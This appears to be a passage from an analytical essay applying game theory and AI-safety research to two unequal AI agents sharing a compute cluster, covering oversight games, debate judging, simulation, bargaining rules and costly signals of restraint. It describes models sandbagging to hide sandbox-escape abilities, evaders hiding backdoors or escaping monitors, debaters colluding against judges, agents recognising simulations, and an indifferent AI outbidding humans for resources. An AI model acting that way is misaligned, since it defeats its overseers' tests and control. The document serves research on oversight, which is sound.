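Suppose the owners of A and B agree that neither will run a system able to break out of the cluster's sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. A system that complies will fail a break-out test, but so will a violator that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. An agreement that required a minimum ability, such as detecting intruders, would be much easier to verify. B's owner may also be deceived, since a model that hides an ability from A's tests may have hidden it from its developer's tests too.

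*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to relationships that continue over time. It also distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from authorization, which is what it is permitted to do. The owners could agree to cap permissions instead of abilities. A could then use the methods that need little skill to check B's list of tools and its share of the processors. But some dangerous abilities, such as breaking out of a sandbox, let a system get around its permissions.

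Tian also distinguishes verification, which limits the claims a system can support, from monitoring, which produces evidence about what the system is like or what it does. A hidden ability benefits B only when B uses it, and monitoring may catch that use. Monitoring therefore gives A some protection against an ability that B would use repeatedly, but very little against one that B needs to use only once.

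The owners could also test each model thoroughly before adding it to the approved list that attestation checks. The tests could still miss a hidden ability, but the owners could pool their effort on a few models. Bergemann and colleagues mention injecting a little noise as one way to bring out abilities that a model is holding back.

### Oversight as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues also measured how well language models oversee one another at different levels of ability. They set up four games between an overseer and a system trying to evade it:

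- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer judges which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the evader hides a malicious function in a working program, and the overseer reviews the code.
- In Wargames, a fictional company's AI tries to escape during five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides what happens.

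The researchers gave each model two Elo scores per game, one for each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess. If the evader's score exceeds the overseer's by D points, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A side's chance of winning is 50% when the scores are equal and 9% when it is 400 points behind. The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

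| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both roles improved, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge improved, the debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both roles improved, the evader faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The monitor improved, the escaping AI did not | 9.4% |

The percentages in the last column are predictions from lines fitted to the results. Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge that guesses is right half the time. The 10% for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic, because in the actual games even the strongest evaders did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers. More capable evaders were also no better at hiding a backdoor, only more likely to write one that worked.

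The predictions allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next if it passes. A chain doesn't always help, because every step has to succeed. Suppose skill in a game rises point for point with general ability, and that overseer and evader are evenly matched when their general abilities are equal. One step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% overall. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage in the game when general abilities are equal, one step succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% overall. Chains are therefore useful mainly when the game already favours the overseer.

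The evaders were following instructions to deceive, and role-playing an escape is different from carrying one out. The models are also old. The result most likely to last is that the outcome depends on the task as well as the gap in ability between checker and evader. A should therefore prefer checks where the checker starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the evader does.

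### Debate with human and AI judges

Debate is meant to let a weaker judge rely on one strong system to expose the errors of another. The results from Engels and colleagues can't show whether this happened, because a more capable judge may have known more answers beforehand. Carro, Mester and colleagues avoided this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) by asking judges for their answers before and after the debate.

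The study used 100 pairs of opposing statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued each pair for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. For comparison, a single copy argued for one statement, true or false, and the judge could ask it questions. The study collected 507 judgements from humans and more than 75,000 from language models. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

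| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Listening to a single system did not help. Human accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell significantly, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

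The study's title is more sweeping than its results. Most of the language models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve, while the humans started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. In another series of experiments, the researchers instructed models to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, while that of the other three large models did not change significantly. Carro and colleagues caution that the instructions told models both to keep to a viewpoint and to revise it for good reasons, so these changes may partly reflect how models resolve conflicting instructions.

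The three small open-weight models are the best stand-ins for agent A because they were furthest behind the debaters. Debate did not significantly improve any of them in any condition, and it left Gemma slightly less accurate than chance. A weak AI judge may therefore do worse after hearing strong systems argue than if it had answered without hearing them.

To hold a debate about B's plans, A would also need a second system that is about as capable as B and would try to expose it. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

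### Paying to simulate the other side

Like SimulatingBot, A could also run a copy of B to see what B does, without understanding how B works. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and then choose the best response to what it sees.

In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation she walks away, because Bobble would profit by making the assistant defect.

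Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox, and the assistant can't tell that it is in one. A new equilibrium appears, in which both sides choose partly at random:

- Bobble's assistant defects 7% of the time. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever it would have defected, so at 7% the expected saving is exactly the $7,000 cost.
- Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly. A defecting assistant then gets $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, which is the same as it gets by cooperating.

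Alice now gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If the price of a simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would simulate just as often, but the assistant would defect only 1% of the time. Above $20,000, a simulation would cost more than the relationship is worth to her. At any positive price, there is still an equilibrium in which she walks away.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation, if it takes few enough resources, makes possible an outcome that is better for both players whenever distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. The original cluster doesn't meet this condition, because if A simulates B and learns that B will cooperate, A's best reply is still to defect. Simulation helps there only if each program simulates the other and is bound to copy the move it finds, as SimulatingBot does.

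In other games, simulation does harm:

- **To the simulated player.** When one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can never benefit from having its move predicted.
- **To the simulator.** In one game, a player that can't simulate gets 2. If it can simulate for free, its opponent may choose a move that would otherwise be a mistake, knowing that the simulator will see it and adapt. The simulator then gets 1.
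- **To both.** Two partners could each earn 100 from a joint project, with the money in an account protected by a password that only the second partner knows. If the first could cheaply simulate the second choosing the password, it would steal the money. The second expects this and refuses to start the project.

An honest B might refuse to be simulated for the same reason, much as A kept its records closed because an inspection would have exposed its unprotected account.

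Simulation also fails if B can recognise it, which is a particular problem when A is weaker. Kovařík and colleagues warn that agents may learn to tell simulation from reality as they become more capable. A can therefore use simulation without understanding B, but must still deceive B into treating the simulation as real.

The results also assume that a simulation predicts B's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers players whose random choices can't be predicted. Suppose that even a free simulation showed Alice only the probability of defection. Bobble could set that probability just below 20%. Alice would still accept, because her expected gain from trusting the assistant would be slightly above zero. Bobble would expect almost $50,000, twice what it gets from honest cooperation.

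### Narrower claims, pooled checkers and trusted tools

A can ask B to replace a claim that A can't judge with several that A can. For the maintenance plan, A might accept only changes that leave A's jobs alone, keep the logs for 30 days and expire unless A renews them. A can check all three conditions without working out B's goals. However, A will reject some good plans that don't meet the conditions, and the conditions cover only the harms that someone anticipated. The method therefore suits routine work best, since most useful plans there look alike.

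Bergemann and colleagues similarly limit the checker's own choices. In one of their models, a weak monitor can't observe the state of the world or do the task itself, but it can observe the stronger system's bias and choose how to reward that system. If the designer limits the monitor to a suitable set of reward schedules, the stronger system will take the action the human wants, even if the designer doesn't know the monitor's own bias. But a strong system's bias is one of the hardest things to check, and the monitor can't set the stronger system's rewards when that system belongs to another company.

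Pooling weak checkers, like pooling monitors, works best when their mistakes are independent, but each checker must also be right more than half the time. A majority vote of three independent checkers is right about 65% of the time if each is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

Carro and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Confidence-weighted votes among human judges were correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. For language models, no form of voting produced a significant gain, and they found no benefit from using seven judges instead of three. Discussion among copies of the same model could make judgments worse. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Requiring the copies to agree reduced accuracy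 from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Mixed panels did better, and discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges also had different invented personalities, so the study can't separate the two effects. If A wants a second opinion, it should still ask a different model and collect the answers before the judges discuss them.

Trusted tools are the most dependable remedy where they apply, because they replace judgement with a fixed procedure. The Airlock's proof checker is one example. If B supplied the checker as well as the proof, A would have to trust B again. A also needs help choosing the rule to prove, and no existing tool can identify the possible harms from B that A has failed to imagine.

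## How restraint should be divided between unequal systems

Even if A could check everything B does, the two agents would still have to settle how much each gives up. The standard payoffs hide this question because they are the same for A and B. Suppose instead that the cluster has 60 spare processors. A has enough work for 20, while B, the more capable agent, has enough for 80.

Without an agreement, each agent keeps killing the other's jobs. B is better at it, so on a typical night B completes the work of 40 processors and A the work of 10. Restarts waste the other 10, which an agreement could save. But each agent would be tempted to break the agreement while the other kept it, because B could then take all 60 processors and A could take the 20 it has work for.

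### Five rules for one block

**The same prohibitions for all.** Suppose neither agent may kill the other's jobs. Free processors then go to whichever agent claims them first, and B is faster, so it might get 55 and leave A with 5. A would refuse, because it gets 10 by fighting. A ban on a tool that only B can operate would instead favour A, since it would restrict only B. Identical prohibitions can therefore favour either side, depending on which agent could do what is banned and which is better at what is still allowed.

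**The same ceiling for all.** If each agent may use at most 30 processors, A uses 20, B uses 30 and 10 sit idle. B would refuse, because it gets 40 by fighting. A ceiling of 40 would give B no more than fighting does, and with a ceiling above 40, the two agents' claims would exceed the block.

Under **equal proportional cuts**, each agent gives up 40%, because together they have work for 100 processors and room for 60. A gets 12 and B gets 48, and both do better than by fighting. A would still refuse if its job were useless with fewer than 15. The rule also rewards exaggeration. If B claimed to have work for 100 processors instead of 80, each agent would be cut by half, so B would get 50 and A would be back at 10.

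One option is to **split the gains from the agreement equally**. The agreement saves 10 processors, so each agent gets 5 more than it would by fighting. A ends up with 15 and B with 45. Neither has a reason to refuse if they agree on what each would get by fighting, but B gains by overstating how well it would do.

They also have to agree on how to measure a gain. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) compares three standard bargaining solutions. The egalitarian solution equalises absolute gains, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalises each side's gain as a fraction of the most it could gain, and the Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains. If the agents measure gains in processors, all three solutions give A 15 processors. But if each processor is worth three times as much to A as to B, and the agents measure gains by that value, the egalitarian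 solution gives A only 12.5, while the other two still give it 15. Two systems trained for different goals have no obvious common unit of value, which is a reason to avoid the egalitarian solution.

The stronger system could take on heavier duties. Suppose A, the weaker system, cuts its use by 10% and B, the stronger, by 47.5%, so that A gets 18 and B gets 42. B still gains 2, but it would refuse if A's share rose to 20. B would also have a reason to hide some of its ability, and A may be unable to detect this. Instead of taking a smaller share, B could accept more inspections or leave a larger deposit.

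### What it takes to keep each agreement

An agreement that both sides accept can still collapse if one of them gains by cheating. With a continuation probability δ of 0.8 and no false alarms, the inequality for repeated dealings requires a detection probability m of at least 0.25 × (T − R)/(R − P).

| Rule | A gets | B gets | m needed to deter A | m needed to deter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prohibition | 5 | 55 | A refuses | 0.08 |
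| Same ceiling of 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 | B refuses |
| Equal proportional cuts | 12 | 48 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Equal gains | 15 | 45 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Heavier duties for B | 18 | 42 | 0.06 | 2.25 (impossible) |

Proportional cuts leave A with so little to lose that only perfect detection deters it. Heavier duties for B leave B with so little to lose that even perfect detection doesn't deter it. The easiest division to enforce gives A 13.3 and B 46.7, because an m of 0.5 is then enough to deter both. If m is 0.75, any division that gives A between 12.5 and 15 will hold. Perfect detection widens that range to between 12 and 16, so a division that gives A more than 16 won't hold under any amount of monitoring.

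A stronger system may also do better than a weaker one when there is no agreement. In the original game, suppose B's payoff for defecting alone is T = 5, with R = 2 and P = 1 as before. B needs an m of at least 0.25 × 3/1 = 0.75. If a better outside option raises its P to 1.5, the requirement becomes 0.25 × 3/0.5 = 1.5, and no level of detection is enough. Bargaining was hard for a similar reason on CT-Bench's unequal boards, where one player could finish without help.

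The owners then have three remedies:

- **Compensation.** A could let B use some of its processors, which raises B's R but not its T, since a defector would take those processors anyway. B's R has to reach 2.2 before perfect detection deters it, and about 2.4 if m is 0.75.
- **Collateral.** With m at 0.75, a deposit of 2 from B is enough.
- **Removing the ability to defect.** If the scheduler blocked most of the ways B could take processors, so that T fell from 5 to 3, the required m would fall from 1.5 to 0.5.

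Compensation is the least attractive of these for A, because it pays B for being dangerous.

### When the stronger side needs the weaker one less

Before B arrived, A could use all 20 processors it had work for. Every division that gives B more than it would get by fighting leaves A with fewer than 20. Mohseni makes the same point about humans and AI, a case analogous to that of two AI systems. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, and once a powerful newcomer arrives, that can be less than the weaker side had before.

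In his model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human support. Two shares matter for humans: x̄, the smallest that keeps their labour and institutions going, and x_h, the share that leaves them exactly as well off as before AI. If the AI does not care about humans, a division that improves on both sides' starting points exists only if

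θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

An AI that gives humans a share x of what it produces keeps 1 − x at full productivity. Alone, it would keep everything but produce only a fraction θ as much, so it never gives up more than 1 − θ. Greater capability multiplies both amounts equally, so it does not change this limit unless it also makes the AI more independent.

In one of Mohseni's numerical cases, AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so humans need only a third of them to match their old payoff. With x̄ at 0.05, exchange can work as long as θ, the share of its productivity that the AI keeps without humans, is below 2/3. An AI that keeps half would give up as much as half of the resources, which is more than humans need. An AI that keeps 80% would give up at most a fifth, leaving humans with at most 71% of their old payoff.

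A low θ makes a good bargain possible but does not ensure it. Suppose θ is 0.3, but the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and humans would lose half their old payoff if talks failed. The AI then needs to offer humans barely more than the half they would keep, which takes about 13% of the resources. Humans accept because refusing is no better. The bargain avoids conflict and waste, but it leaves humans with about half their old payoff.

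Mohseni solved a version of the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. The exchange condition held in 62.3% of them, but both sides gained in only 36.8%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

The weaker side may also have leverage from the harm it can do. Mohseni's γ is the harm that humans can do to the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. When humans have this leverage, the AI will give up as much as 1 − θ + γ. If the AI needs nothing from humans, γ alone must exceed x_h, which is 1/3 in the numerical case. But γ shrinks as the AI grows, so a loss equal to 40% of the AI's output today would be 4% if its output rose tenfold. Even a large γ would not make the relationship good for both sides, because the AI would still do better if humans were absent.

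For A and B, θ is the part of B's work that B could do without A. A's leverage also depends on being hard to replace. Mohseni shows that if several identical suppliers can provide what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. This is a serious problem for A, since anyone with access to its weights can create identical suppliers.

Once B needs nothing from A and A cannot hurt it, B has no self-interested reason to accept a mutual limit. Any restraint towards A then has to come from B itself or from a third party that can still constrain B. In Mohseni's model, an AI restrains itself because it puts weight on the human payoff. In the numerical case, a fully independent AI needs a weight of at least 0.84 to restrain itself if its capability is 10, and at least 0.98 if its capability is 100. The exact values depend on the units of payoff. The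 rise towards 1 depends on the stronger assumption that the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to the human need for them.

### Objections to Mohseni's argument

One objection is that some very unequal partners in nature have stayed together, such as cells and their mitochondria. Mohseni replies that these partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The weaker partner loses its position when it is no longer needed. In the United States, for example, the number of horses and mules fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

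Others argue that growth will let AIs support humans with little sacrifice. Mohseni agrees that this lowers the amount of care an AI needs, and in his model that amount stays bounded if resources become more productive in human hands as fast as the AI becomes more capable. But an AI with no care for humans still loses something on every unit it gives away, so a small sacrifice does not by itself give it a reason to support them.

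An AI that doesn't need humans might also leave them alone. Mohseni concedes that humans would then keep what they had, but he thinks an AI with open-ended goals would want their resources and could take them without violence by outbidding humans for land and energy. The possibility of being left alone is a stronger objection for two AI systems than for humanity as a whole. If A's processors are in a block that B cannot reach, A loses nothing when talks fail, however capable B is.

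Finally, laws might protect the weaker side. Mohseni answers that laws must either make the AI worse off when it violates them, which is a form of γ, or rely on an enforcer who can still control the AI. If the enforcer is another AI, the weaker side depends on that AI's goals. This reply is correct but incomplete, because a scheduler with fixed rules can be an enforcer without having goals.

The model assumes several of its main premises, including that AI becomes more independent and harder to hurt as it becomes more capable. It therefore shows what would follow from growing independence, but gives no evidence of how fast independence is growing.

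### When one side is about to become stronger

An agreement can fail today because one side will be stronger tomorrow. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) studies this problem for states, which are again only an analogy. Suppose A and B share a resource worth 1 a night, and δ is 0.8, so having all of it from now on is worth 5. Either can start a fight, and the winner keeps everything. Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.5. B has a 30% chance of winning tonight, but an upgrade will raise this to 80% from tomorrow.

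If A fights tonight, it expects 0.7 × 5 − 0.5 = 3 and B expects 1. If A waits, fighting tomorrow will be worth only 0.2 × 5 − 0.5 = 0.5 to it, and B can offer it that much and no more. Even if B lets A have the whole resource tonight, waiting is worth only

1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4.

So A fights, although both agents would prefer a permanent division that gave A 65% of the resource. That division would be worth 3.25 to A and 1.75 to B. B would promise it tonight, but both know that after the upgrade B would do better by demanding 90%.

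Neither side has misjudged the other, and A does not expect B to attack. In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. He suggests that a rising power may benefit from giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because that removes the other side's reason to strike first. For example, B's owner could postpone the upgrade or give A part of the new hardware.

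Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same cause behind several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the parties could save by not fighting. If both are patient and fighting destroys a fraction d of the value, a rise of Δ in one side's chance of winning leads to a fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

With d at 0.2, this means any rise of more than 25 percentage points. A rise of 50 points is therefore more dangerous in one step than in several. AI systems are especially exposed to sudden shifts because an owner can replace B's model overnight.

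A concession can cause such a shift too. If A gives B permission to restart jobs, B may use that permission to extract another concession. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal may have contributed to a war that both governments wanted to avoid.

Mohseni applies the problem to humans who can halt AI development before AI becomes independent of them. In a numerical example, if the AI gives human welfare no weight, humans would halt development in 65% of later situations even though another deal would have been better for both sides. The share is 86% if the weight is 0.8 and zero if it is at least 0.998. Moderate care for human welfare makes such halts more common than no care does, because it gives humans a better deal now and so more to lose later.

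### How a stronger system can make its restraint believable

B may intend to treat A well after the upgrade and still be unable to convince A of this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they have no reason to attack first. The analysis applies to A and B only by analogy.

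They consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on its later conduct.

| Signal | When B pays | Example on the cluster | Does it deter B from exploiting A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A contract with a penalty | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Giving up a week of processing | No |
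| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Giving up some processing every week | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the gain |

Sunk costs and installment costs do not show that B is committed here, because a B that plans to exploit A gains more from keeping A calm until the upgrade than an honest B does, and so has even more reason to pay them. Sunk costs can show commitment in other settings, where only a party that means what it says will pay them. In the basic models, penalties and deposits do not reveal which kind of B has made the promise either, but they work by making exploitation unprofitable for both kinds.

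Two problems remain. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem, in which a deposit that is very large for a party today may matter little to it once it has become far richer. The second is the type shift problem, in which a party that is sincere now may want something different later. In states, this happens when the leadership changes. Suppose A would lose 1 by fighting B now and 5 if B exploited it. A then has a reason to hold off only if it thinks the chance that B will turn aggressive is at most 1/5. B's owner could cause such a change by retraining B, so a promise from B is worth little unless it also binds the owner.

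A deposit also raises practical difficulties, because B could wait until it gets the deposit back and then defect, or use its new power to seize the deposit. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a jurisdiction that the United States does not control, while letting the United States use them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. Similarly, B's owner could run part of B's work on machines that a third party controls.

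A foreclosure guarantee goes further and makes exploitation very difficult or impossible. One version would build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, and another would build systems that refuse to use them even on their operator's orders. Patell and Guest list four obstacles:

1. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably.
2. Rivals would need to verify both the known systems and the absence of secret ones.
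3. A harmless-looking system could still contribute to research that leads to weapons.
4. A system bound by the guarantee could help to build a successor that is not.

They think narrow limits are more promising. A weapon that switches itself off outside a certain area needs only its location, whereas one that fires only in response to an attack must detect whether an attack has happened, and either side might deceive it. On the cluster, the equivalent of the area limit is a credential that works only on B's own processors. It requires no judgement about B's motives, and it would also apply to B's next model, as long as B's owner cannot issue a new credential.

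Patell and Guest concede that restraint is very hard to prove to a rival that feels certain it faces a dominant and hostile power. A rival with doubts is easier to persuade, because a signal only has to lower its fear enough that an attack is not worthwhile. Patell and Guest draw on theory and historical precedent. They have not tested any of these measures, and they call the deposits and automatic limits speculative.

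### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and other capital ships, in the ratio 5:5:3 for the first three and about 1.7 each for France and Italy. These figures roughly followed the strength of the existing fleets, so the treaty resembled a rule of equal proportional cuts. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure but accepted 60% in return for a promise by the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. That promise was both compensation and a partial foreclosure guarantee, because a fleet without nearby bases would have had more difficulty attacking Japan.

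The limits on capital ships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, lasted for more than a decade. The treaty restricted the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, so competition moved to cruisers until another treaty limited their number in 1930. By 1934 Japan was demanding the same ceiling for all the leading navies. The United States and Britain refused, Japan gave notice that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

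Proportional cuts preserve an old ranking even after the lower-ranked party has stopped accepting it, and Japan's complaint about the ratio fits this weakness. But Japan's army had also seized Manchuria in 1931, and opponents of naval limits had gained influence within the navy, so a more generous ratio might not have saved the treaty. The case shows that an unequal agreement can hold for years when violations are visible and the weaker side gets something in return, though one case cannot show which rule works best.

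### Stable divisions and fair ones

A division of the spare block is stable if neither agent gains by refusing or cheating, but a fair division may not be stable. Suppose the owners of A and B paid equally for the block, so that each agent has a claim to 30 processors. A can use only 20, so B could have the other 40. Many people would call that fair, and it would leave A as well off as before B arrived. But B gets 40 by fighting anyway, so it would lose nothing if the agreement ended, and no probability of detection would deter it from cheating.

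Dividing the gains equally is stable if m is at least 0.75, but it is fair only if the starting point is fair. B's share of 45 depends on how good it is at killing A's jobs. If B were worse at this, and fighting gave A 15 and B 35, the same rule would give A 20 and B 40, even though the owners' payments and the agents' needs would be unchanged.

The owners can therefore bring the stable division closer to the fair one by limiting what B can do to A when there is no agreement. If the scheduler reserved 20 processors exclusively for A, A could use them without B's consent, and B would still have 40.
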